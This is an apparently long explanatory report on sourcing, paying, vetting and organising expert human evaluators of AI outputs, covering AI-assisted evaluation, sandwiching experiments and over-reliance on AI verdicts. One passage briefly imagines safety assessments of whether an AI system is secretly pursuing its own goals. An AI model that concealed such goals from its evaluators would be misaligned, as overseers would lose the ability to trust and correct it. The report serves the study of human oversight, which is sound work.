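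The new questions have to be harder, and Esposito and Zhang argue that very few people can write them. Writing them takes deep knowledge of the subject, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail and skill in designing tests. Esposito and Zhang call people who have all of these "the evaluative 1%" and argue that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones, because the larger group would mostly write questions that are too easy.

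Their own formula is less strict because it adds up the value of all the questions. With the bell curve above, ten thousand questions that are three units too easy are worth about 111 well-matched ones. At four units too easy, they are worth only about three. A large number of questions can therefore make up for the writers' lower expertise, but this abruptly stops working once the models are far ahead of the writers.

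The claim about cost is weaker because it depends on Esposito and Zhang's assumption that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last. A question that is hard for a model doesn't always need an author with rare expertise, as the overcrowded chart at Epoch AI showed. Mercor reports a top score of only 27.4% on 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys, so practising lawyers can apparently still write tasks that the best models fail.

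Many occupations also remain largely untested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 208 of 923 US occupations have at least one task covered by five or more test prompts. Among healthcare practitioner occupations, only 12 of 89 do. The map includes only public tests of AI agents that models have not yet mastered, and Mercor makes money by filling such gaps. Even so, a developer may learn more by hiring ordinary practitioners in a neglected occupation than by searching for an even better physicist.

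### What the pay data show

Esposito and Zhang support their argument with records from micro1, one of the intermediary firms, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15% to 25% more per hour from AI work than from their main job. The premium was 35% to 50% in the quarter with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks.

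Esposito and Zhang also sorted the tasks into four groups by difficulty. After they controlled for field, credentials and experience, the premium was 28 percentage points higher in the hardest group than in the easiest. The gap remained large when they also controlled for how long the tasks took, so the extra time doesn't seem to fully explain why harder tasks pay more.

A pay premium does not prove there is a shortage, however. Contractors usually get no paid holiday or sick leave and may spend hours waiting for work. Someone who could earn $100 an hour in a salaried job is no better off earning $125 an hour from AI tasks if one hour in five is unpaid. Difficult tasks may also be more tiring or offer fewer hours.

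The 28-point gap also can't confirm that costs rise ever more steeply, because the premium could produce the same gap by growing in equal steps across the four groups. The data don't track changes over time, so they can't show whether experts are becoming scarcer. They also come from a firm that sells expert labour and benefits if customers believe it is scarce. The results are about as consistent with ordinary compensation for demanding and insecure work as with a shortage in the top group.

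### Credentials or a work test

Someone hiring evaluators first has to decide what counts as evidence of expertise. A degree or licence is quick to check and rules out most unsuitable applicants. It is weaker evidence that a person can judge a particular output, because a licence covers a whole profession. Mozibox's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor’s Medical Role* (2025) recounts that one doctor who applied to Mercor asked whether "general practitioner" in the advert included other specialties, and the recruiter could not answer.

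Applicants can also use someone else's credentials. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, found people on the freelance site Fiverr who offered legal advice under the names and registration numbers of real solicitors, so looking up the number would not have exposed them. One client grew suspicious because the answers felt like a chatbot's and the seller refused to speak on the phone. He looked up and rang the solicitor's law firm, which told him the profile was fake.

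Hoffman's *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (2026) describes a similar problem at expert networks, which arrange for investors to consult specialists. The networks now add identity checks with questions designed to trip up AI avatars. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) reports that a single advert for a remote job drew AI-written applications and an impersonator. None of these cases involved evaluators of AI systems, but those jobs are also remote and often well paid. The safest check is Eli's, which is to contact the applicant's employer or university through details found independently and ask whether the applicant is the same person they know.

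Many firms add an interview and a test. Contrary Research reports that Mercor built an AI tool that conducts 20-minute video interviews. The company's advert for generalists describes a three-minute version, followed by a short paid assessment. The screening in the radiologist advert covers clinical experience and the ability to write a grading rubric. Writing a rubric is a better test of the job, since an excellent radiologist may never have had to explain in writing what makes a report acceptable.

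A work test doesn't measure an applicant's ability if someone else completes it. The recruiter can guard against this by going through the answers with the applicant in a live conversation and changing a detail of the case to see whether the applicant adjusts their judgement. The test should also include wrong outputs that look right, as in the trial used to set the level of expertise. Credentials are best used to shortlist applicants for the test, whose results should then determine who is hired.

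### Answers written by AI

People who pass a vetting test honestly may still use a chatbot to do the work afterwards. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. All three said reviewers are not allowed to use AI, and two knew of people who had lost their jobs for using it. One said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI in this way.

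Cox also obtained instructions for contractors who review the work of others. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Signs of AI use include repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers must not tell contractors which signs they noticed, because that would make future cheating harder to spot. But this secrecy also makes it hard for an honest contractor with a formulaic style to answer an accusation of cheating.

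These signs appear only in written work, so they can't expose an evaluator who copies a chatbot's verdict and clicks "approve". A better check is to include outputs that popular chatbots are known to misjudge. An evaluator who repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as one chatbot is probably using it. A copied verdict matters more than the loss of an original answer, because the developer would believe a human had independently checked the output when it had only paid for another model's verdict.

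### Contractors or employees

Contractors suit work that comes in bursts. A developer might need three days of work from a doctor who knows Rwandan primary care, then nothing more for a year. In its advert for generalists, Mercor offers 10 to 20 hours a week and warns that projects may end early.

Contractors bear most of the cost of this flexibility. In the union's survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, found that Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings. These sources may overstate the problem, because unions campaign against these conditions and the least satisfied workers may be the most likely to answer such surveys.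 But if the complaints are roughly right, the experts with the best alternatives will leave first. An employer would see this as high turnover among its most accurate evaluators, but only if it measures accuracy.

Employees have more reason to stay than contractors do, and they can learn a system's weaknesses over months, but they depend on one company for their whole income. The intermediaries that supply contractors also depend on AI developers. One of them, Mercor, got about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that build AI models. An intermediary that delivers too many unwelcome verdicts might reasonably worry about its next contract.

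How much an evaluator's financial tie to the developer matters depends on how the judgement will be used. A developer has good reason to want honest ratings when it uses them to improve a model, but it benefits from lenient ones when they go into a published test score or a decision to release the model. To check for bias, whoever runs the evaluation can remove the developer's name from some of the outputs and also give them to equally qualified people with no financial tie to the developer. If the paid evaluators approve noticeably more of these outputs, their income may be affecting their judgement.

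A developer with influence over a test can bias it in its own favour even if evaluators grade every answer fairly. Esposito and Zhang point out that the developer can steer the test towards subjects where its models do well, or have unfavourable questions retired early. They propose publicly funded testing institutes, independent of AI companies, that would recruit and pay top evaluators themselves. These institutes would keep current questions secret, to stop them leaking into training data, but publish who wrote them and how the institute chose them.

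### A few experts for a long time, or many briefly

Hiring many people for a short time covers more specialties and limits the damage that one bad evaluator can do, but each person has to learn the task from scratch. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A small permanent group avoids that problem and gradually learns how the system tends to fail.

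Members of a small group may share the same blind spots, especially if they studied under the same people or learned the job from the same manual. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of flaws will get past all three. Now suppose that 10% of flaws are of a kind none of them was taught to notice, and that each misses about 11% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but about 10% of flaws now get past all three, more than twelve times as many.

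A shared gap in training can look like success because the reviewers agree with each other. Detecting it requires inserting known errors and recording which ones each reviewer misses. In the example, any two reviewers would both miss 4% of the errors if their mistakes were unrelated, but 11% with the shared gap. Some of the overlap will come from errors that are hard for everyone, so the comparison should include a reviewer from another school or country. If that reviewer easily catches the errors the others miss, the others' training is probably the cause.

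Choosing evaluators who agree with the researchers makes ratings consistent, but it also tends to select people who make the same mistakes as the researchers. OpenAI chose its contractors for InstructGPT partly on this basis. No one seems to have measured how often expert evaluators of AI agree because they trained together. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small core group for its experience and regularly bring in outsiders to judge some of the same outputs.

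### Paying by the hour or by quality

An hourly wage gives people no reason to rush, but employers who pay by the hour often set a time limit as well. One person who rated Google's AI answers for a contractor had her limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words cut from 30 minutes to 15, according to *Human Resources Director*. If reading takes two minutes and the answer contains ten factual claims, the cut reduces the time for checking each claim from 168 seconds to 78. More than half of the workers with time targets in the union's survey thought the targets were often too short for accurate work.

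Employers can usually detect rushing from their records. Evaluators who rush finish many tasks just before the time limit, catch fewer known errors when the limit is shortened, and approve more outputs towards the end of a shift. Shorter deadlines may also lead evaluators to submit more answers written by chatbots.

Paying evaluators for quality requires a way to measure it. If the employer rewards agreement with other evaluators, an expert who spots what everyone else missed loses money. Bonuses for correct verdicts on outputs with known answers avoid this problem, but they are expensive when flaws are rare.

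Suppose an evaluator gets a fixed fee per output and could spend 20 more minutes on each one. At $90 an hour, that time is worth $30. If 10% of outputs contain a flaw and the extra care raises the chance of catching it from 40% to 90%, the evaluator finds one more flaw for every 20 outputs. The bonus would have to be $600 per flaw to cover the extra time. If the employer inserts enough errors that 30% of outputs are flawed, a bonus of $200 is enough. The employer must also penalize evaluators for rejecting good outputs, or they will earn the most by rejecting everything.

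For difficult judgements, a good hourly wage without a tight time limit seems the best default. Employers can then use known errors to help decide who gets more work, which rewards careful evaluators without tying pay to each flaw.

### Too many applicants, too few experts

Sacra says Mercor has a pool of more than 300,000 professionals, of whom about 30,000 work in a given week. Many workers say they want more tasks than they get, though some of those not working in a given week will be busy or no longer interested. A researcher at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, interviewed data workers and found that specialised tasks pay 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour but are rare and hard to get. Most interviewees did general tasks for very little pay.

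A surplus of applicants like this can exist alongside a shortage of top experts, because the two groups are mostly different people. Layoffs and a poor job market for graduates increase the number of applicants, but not the number of specialists in general relativity, who probably have secure jobs and no reason to look at job adverts.

A surplus of applicants can make the experts harder to find. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are good enough. A test that passes 90% of the good applicants and 5% of the others will pass 18 good ones and 49 others, so only 27% of those who pass are suitable. If another 1,000 people apply and none of them is suitable, that share falls to about 15%. With the original 1,000 applicants, adding a second, unrelated test with the same error rates would raise the share from 27% to 87%, but it would also reject about two more good people.

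For the rarest expertise, it makes more sense to approach people directly, as First Proof did with its referees, than to advertise more widely. Higher pay may help if it persuades qualified people to give up some of their other work, but it can't quickly increase their number, because the expertise takes years of practice.

### Why some experts refuse

Some of the few qualified people will not want the job. In the union's survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. They were doing the work anyway, so these figures don't show how many others had turned it down. There is little evidence of outright refusal, and most of it concerns people who started the work and then left.

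Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models for Mercor in Portuguese and creative writing. *Human Resources Director* reports that within about a week the model had learned her corrections and no longer needed them. She came to feel that "my job is actually making this more of a monster" and left for a job in sales. Amanda Brown, a biologist at a Texas university, complained about increasing hours, tighter deadlines and discouraging feedback from supervisors.

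An expert who refuses the work gives up the pay, but in a large profession the developer can hire someone else, which may be why many people accept work they dislike. A refusal matters much more in a tiny specialty. If only five qualified people are available and two refuse, the developer loses 40% of its potential evaluators.

An objector who stays is worse for the developer than one who leaves. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer, or chose at random, to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That is probably right for a large group. If 100 raters are each right 80% of the time and one of them starts reversing every choice, the share of correct ratings falls only to 79.4%, but with three raters it falls to 60%.

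Testing evaluators on work with known errors would quickly expose a consistent saboteur, but it wouldn't make anyone more willing to take the job. Some experts who refuse to train their replacement might agree to check a medical system for dangerous mistakes, since that work protects patients. Recruiters who can honestly tell experts how their judgements will be used may therefore attract people whom higher pay would not. Nobody appears to have tested this, and intermediaries often don't tell contractors which company they are working for.

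## Dividing one judgement among several specialists

When nobody knows enough to judge an output alone, several people may know enough between them. Scientists formed larger teams as they specialised, and evaluators could do the same. But evaluators get less warning than inventors when they combine their knowledge badly, because a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one, while inventors tend to end up with a device that doesn't work.

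### Parts, disciplines and types of error

Suppose an AI system has written a 60-page plan for a clinical trial. The quickest way to divide the review is by part. A pharmacologist reads the 20 pages on dosing, a statistician the 20 on analysis, and a physician the 20 on recruiting patients. The dosing pages might recommend a dose that is safe only for people with healthy kidneys, while the recruitment criteria allow people with kidney disease to enroll. Each specialist could approve their part, and the trial would still give some patients a dangerous dose.

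If the organiser divides the work by discipline, all three people read all 60 pages and judge whatever concerns their own field. The pharmacologist would then see the recruitment rules and probably notice the problem, but the total reading triples.

The organiser can also divide the work by type of error. One person checks that the cited studies support the plan's claims, another redoes the arithmetic, and a physician looks for risks to patients. This saves specialists' time because some of these jobs need little expertise, but nobody looks for a type of error that the organiser didn't assign.

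The organiser then has to combine the verdicts. If four specialists each wrongly reject 10% of sound outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated, the four will unanimously approve only 66% of sound outputs. Going with the majority would avoid many of these false alarms, but a lone objector may be the only one able to see a flaw. It is safer to ask the objector for a specific reason and have someone check it.

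### Using specialists who can only rule answers out

Yin and colleagues devised a method for multiple-choice questions that no single specialist can answer, where each option belongs to a different specialty, such as a choice between four diagnoses. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. If a cardiologist says yes, the organiser has the full answer, but a no provides only a complementary label, which rules out one answer without identifying the right one.

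Complementary labels are enough to estimate how often an AI model is right. Let $K$ be the number of options, $A$ the model's accuracy, and $q$ the share of cases in which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When the model is right, it has always avoided that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options. The specialist was a random choice, so the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them, and the model has avoided it with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. Therefore

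$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

which rearranges to

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options and $q = 0.90$, the model's accuracy is $3 \times 0.90 - 2 = 0.70$. The model is wrong 30% of the time, and in a third of those cases it chooses the option the specialist ruled out.

A complementary label carries less information than a full answer. Yin and colleagues calculated how many it takes to estimate accuracy equally precisely:

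$$n_{\text{complementary}} = \left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n_{\text{full}}$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time on four-option questions, the factor is $1 + 2/0.8 = 3.5$. So 350 complementary labels give the same standard error as 100 full answers, four percentage points. The factor grows quickly with the number of options. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, matching one full answer takes 71 complementary labels.

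### The experiments

Yin and colleagues ran the experiments without specialists, using datasets with known answers to generate the replies that perfectly reliable specialists would have given. In the finance test, a language model assigned Japanese company reports to one of 16 industries. In the medical test, it assigned research paper abstracts to disease categories. The table gives the model's estimated accuracy, with standard errors in brackets.

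| Test | Full answers only | Complementary labels only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 company reports | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| 3,269 company reports | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |

Adding the complementary labels cut the standard error by about a quarter for the medical abstracts, but helped much less for the smaller set of company reports. Asking one random specialist about each of the 496 reports yields about 31 full answers and 465 complementary labels, and adding those labels reduced the standard error only from 7.1 to 6.5 points.

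With so many options, it would be better to pass each report from one specialist to the next until someone recognises it. That takes 8.4 replies per report on average, so 496 replies would produce about 59 full answers, compared with the equivalent of about 37 from the random method. With four options and a model that is right 80% of the time, the two methods are about equally efficient.

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels as a training signal for two search programs, ADAS and AFlow. These programs try out many sequences of prompts and steps and keep those that score best, without retraining the model itself. The best sequences from ADAS and AFlow both scored 47.2% on GPQA. They scored 88.1% and 86.8% respectively on mathematics questions, and 67.8% and 68.9% on the medical abstracts. They beat hand-designed sequences on all three tests.

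These scores are slightly inflated, because Yin and colleagues ran each search with both $q$ and the corrected estimate $A$ as the score and reported the better result. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with $q$ but only 42.4% with $A$. Yin and colleagues attribute this gap to the extra noise in $A$, but $A$ always rises and falls with $q$, so both rank sequences in the same order on the same labels. The gap must come from how the search program uses the numbers, or from luck.

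### When the method breaks down

The organiser must be able to list the possible answers in advance, so this method cannot be used for most essays, proofs and research plans. Each answer must also belong to one specialty. Lupus, for instance, can affect the skin, kidneys and joints, so it is unclear which specialist should be able to rule it out.

Specialists must also be right when they rule an answer out. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, tested something similar by showing crowd workers a picture with four labels and asking them to pick a wrong one. Depending on the set of pictures, the workers mistakenly picked the correct label in 2.8% to 5.2% of cases. Image classifiers trained on these labels with one standard method reached 35% accuracy, compared with 64% when trained on simulated labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the workers' mistakes.

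Mistakes of this size would also badly distort the accuracy estimate. If 4% of complementary labels rule out the right answer, a model that is right 80% of the time on four-option questions will appear to be right only 71% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 84% of the time. Specialists may make fewer mistakes than crowd workers who earned three cents for every ten pictures, but they would also face harder questions.

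Even with perfect specialists, the method only estimates how often a model is right. That estimate can help a developer decide whether to release a diagnostic system, but a doctor can't use it to check whether a particular diagnosis is correct.

Yin and colleagues suggest extending the method to software faults by asking each component's engineer whether the fault lies there. But suppose one component sends a delay in seconds and another reads it as milliseconds. Both engineers could truthfully say their component works as designed, and the organiser would rule out every component without finding the fault.

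### What falls between specialists

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a mistake of this kind. One team used English units for a key operation and another used metric units, according to NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*. Edward Weiler, a senior NASA official, blamed the loss on the checks that should have caught the error, rather than on the error itself. SpaceNews reported that the investigating board found eight contributing causes, including too little consideration of the mission as a total system and no complete end-to-end test of the navigation software.

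AI agents that share a programming job make similar mistakes. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents each wrote half of a program for student grades. One stored the records as lists and the other as dictionaries, and the combined program failed all 31 tests. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reports a larger experiment with pairs of code changes that each worked alone. In tasks built to provoke conflicts, the two changes interfered with each other in 97% of pairs, and telling an agent about the other change fixed 82% of the failures.

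Those rates don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed the tasks to cause it. When they looked at pairs of changes from real projects, they rarely found unresolved conflicts in code that people had already reviewed. Ordinary review and testing may therefore catch most of these faults in software, where someone can run the combined program, but a medical argument or a safety assessment can't be tested that way.

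In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a safety assessment based on ten research papers, each providing evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Every paper may be sound on its own terms, but all ten might depend on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave.

Studies that rely on the same theory can all fail together, just as reviewers with a shared blind spot can. If each study would miss a dangerous system 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and every study fails when it is, that chance rises to at least 5%. Ten specialists who each check one paper could approve all ten without anyone noticing that the papers depend on the same theory.

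### Checking a long task in pieces

The best-known experiment on dividing a large task for human evaluators used novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family summarise short passages, then summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, evaluators compared a summary only with the text it was made from. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and having people read them in full would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

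The method produced believable summaries of whole books, but people who had read the books rated these summaries well below those of individual sections. Small errors accumulated from one level to the next. Only about 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven.

Evaluators who saw only one piece could not detect some errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage, and an evaluator with only that passage would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also point to growing love or resentment that an author conveys through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can be missing from the final summary even if every chapter summary is good.

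Today's models can read a whole novel at once, but evaluators still don't have time to, so the problem remains for them. It also appears in the more recent *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which had scientists check 102 statements from three reports by an AI research system. They found 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate and 82.1% of those about earlier literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two. The last figure is rough because it comes from only about 19 statements, but it suggests that evaluators should spend a large share of their time on the places where an argument combines its sources.

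Even small pieces can take a long time to check. In *QUEST* (2026), people inspected 100 automatically generated training tasks, each with a question, a rubric and a program to apply the rubric. A single task could contain more than 100 criteria and take over an hour to inspect. The inspectors found four distinct faults, three of which were mismatches between components, such as a question that left out a condition the rubric required.

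Bowkis and colleagues add that some pieces will still require difficult judgements on which experts disagree. They argue that dividing a task is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

### How journals review work that spans several fields

Academic journals have divided judgements among specialists for decades. *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research* (Vesma, 2026) reports a survey of 164 researchers at a British university and interviews with 12. One reviewer said that people reviewing interdisciplinary papers are unlikely to be able to judge the whole paper. In principle, an editor could choose reviewers whose combined expertise covers it. But one editor typically sends 15 to 20 invitations, and sometimes as many as 100, to get two reviewers, so does not try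 to match their expertise closely to the paper.

Some reviewers fill gaps in their expertise by quietly asking colleagues for help. One physical scientist did so openly, included the colleagues' replies in the report, and advised the editor to consult one of them properly. But nobody was responsible for obtaining the missing expertise, and the editor just forwarded the replies to the paper's authors and later published the paper despite the reviewer's doubts.

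These experiences come from volunteers at one university, more than half of whom had worked with Vesma before. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a much larger study, gives a milder picture. It examined 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 science and technology journals. A one-standard-deviation increase in how many fields a paper's topic spanned was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of acceptance. The same increase in the range of fields it cited was associated with a 0.9 point higher chance. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary showed no penalty for either.

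Journals therefore don't seem to treat such papers very unfairly, but acceptance rates can't show whether reviewers catch errors that fall between fields, because a journal that missed all of them might accept more papers. Testing this would require inserting errors that only a reader who combines two fields could see, and neither study did this.

### Who checks the joins, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to make one person responsible for how the parts fit together. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for scientific research, requires a separate check of this kind whenever agents combine their results. The check must cover consistency between the parts, the points where they connect and the assumptions they share. According to the paper, this check is one of the easiest requirements to leave out in practice.

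With human evaluators, the coordinator can ask each specialist to write down what they are assuming about the other parts. In the clinical trial, the pharmacologist would write "patients have healthy kidneys", and the coordinator would check this against the recruitment rules. The coordinator must understand each field well enough to recognise a conflict, but doesn't need to be an expert in every one. *Seven recommendations for scientists, universities, and funders to embrace interdisciplinarity* proposes choosing reviewers who have done interdisciplinary research themselves. If no such person is available, it recommends giving specific criteria to reviewers from a single field.

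Vesma suggests that reviewers work as a team and write one report, in which each reviewer scores their confidence in judging each aspect of the paper. The scores would show the editor which parts nobody feels able to judge. The reviewers should record their own verdicts before they talk, as in a trial of evaluators.

Another safeguard is to have the specialists' work overlap. Each specialist also reads some of a neighbour's part, and the organiser looks for people whose knowledge extends into the next field, such as a pharmacologist who has worked with kidney patients. The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many flaws remain, with the same method as comparing two experts' lists of qualified people. If one reader finds six flaws in the shared pages, another finds five, and three are the same, there are probably about ten in total, and the readers have found eight of them. As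 before, the estimate tends to be too low.

The table shows how much time these safeguards might add if the organiser divides the 80-hour judgement from the earlier staffing example among four specialists. The hours are illustrative.

| Task | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|
| Four specialists each judge one part | 80 |
| Each specialist reads a quarter of a neighbour's part | 20 |
| A coordinator reads the whole output | 8 |
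| The coordinator compares all six pairs of parts | 12 |
| All five people meet for two hours | 10 |
| Total | 130 |

A pool with 2,000 hours a year could judge about 15 such outputs instead of 25. The extra 50 hours per output is a lot for routine work, where the coordinator alone may be enough at 20 extra hours, but it is well worth spending on a clinical trial or a decision to release a powerful AI system.

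The time needed to check how the parts fit together rises steeply with the number of parts. Four parts form six pairs, but ten form 45. At two hours a pair, comparing them all would take 90 hours, more than the specialists spend on the parts themselves. The coordinator can skip some pairs because their parts are unrelated. Still, an organiser who can find three people with broad knowledge should usually choose them over ten narrow specialists, even if each of the three needs longer to judge their part.

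## Giving evaluators help from AI

Dividing a judgement among specialists takes more of their time, and they are already scarce. Help from AI might instead let less expert people make the judgement, or let experts make it faster. In the staffing example, the pool could judge 25 outputs a year, partly because only 2% of the field knew enough. The pool could judge 125 if AI help raised that share to 10%, or 50 if the share stayed at 2% but each judgement took half the time.

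AI help can also be wrong, and an evaluator who can't judge the output may not be able to judge the help. Good help makes evaluators approve fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, while merely persuasive help may make them approve more outputs, whether right or wrong.

### Testing non-experts against experts

In 2021, AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that an AI model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the experts score the results at the end. The ordinary people stand in for future overseers who know less than the system they supervise, and the experts catch mistakes that those overseers could not see.

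*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first trial, which used a now long-outdated model. Participants could chat with the model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and concerned stories of about 5,000 words, too long to finish in the five minutes participants had.

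| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, though not as well as experts. The trial's results came from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth from each group for doing too well without help to count as a non-expert. No experts took part, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not.

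In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. They were less likely to be right after longer conversations with the model.

The numbers fit this explanation well. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 57%, the same as people scored without the model. Suppose they instead copy the model's answers to the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, which was its overall score with a plain prompt. They will score about 76%, almost exactly what people with the model scored, without judging anything the model wrote. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its overseers know.

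### When evaluators lack the knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The topics were medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, three of which the model answered correctly. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by always copying its answer.

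Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a gap that could be due to chance. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have wasted some of the freelancers' time.

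Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

Participants who had seen an AI answer became more confident in it after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. If a wrong answer rests on six claims, five of them true, someone who checks three at random has a 50% chance of finding only true ones, and may then trust the answer more than before.

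Someone who knows only that a system is right 75% of the time can reasonably trust it, but an evaluator has to notice the 25% of cases where it is wrong. Twenty minutes of research did little to help people do that. Accepting wrong advice from an AI system is called over-reliance. It can be hard to detect from overall accuracy alone, because people who copy a good system score well.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

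*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether some kinds of help cause less over-reliance than others. The evaluators were online workers recruited for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. They judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as ground truth.

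Jain and colleagues also trained a second AI model to check the sentences. This AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict.

The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of the people, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority vote. The majority vote was more accurate than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater.

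Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI rater's for the other 1,638. The overall accuracy of such a mixture is

$$A = s\,h + (1-s)\,m$$

where $s$ is the share of cases sent to people, $h$ is the people's accuracy on those cases and $m$ is the AI's accuracy on the rest. Here $s$ was 14.6%, $h$ was 71.3% and $m$ was about 92%, so the mixture was right 89.3% of the time.

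Next, the researchers varied what people saw while judging the uncertain sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI rater's work, and a tenth saw none. Without help, individuals were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict. No other kind of help made a statistically significant difference. With nine comparisons, chance alone would produce one result this strong roughly one time in five, so this finding is less certain than it looks.

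Splitting the sentences by whether the AI rater was right helps explain the difference. The last number in the table follows from the paper's overall figures.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |

The verdict and reasoning helped people most when the AI rater was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. It was wrong on 40% of these sentences, so the harm offset most of the benefit. People can accept a verdict with reasons without judging the evidence themselves, whereas quotations alone still require them to decide whether the source supports the sentence. Even when the AI reached the wrong verdict, its search may have found the right web page.

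People still relied too much on the AI when they were warned that it might be mistaken, or when they were offered a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they were accurate enough. Quotations also made people spend much longer on each sentence than people without help did.

A larger group with quotations then judged the same 280 sentences. Their majority vote was right on 84.5%, which raised the mixture's accuracy to 91.3%. Perfect evaluators would have raised it to only about 93.5%. Online workers with quotations thus made about half the improvement that perfect evaluators could have made over online workers without quotations.

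Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because the larger group included people who had taken part before. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. They scored 74.1% on the uncertain ones, slightly more than beginners had scored with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters. Seeing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered their score to 70.0%.

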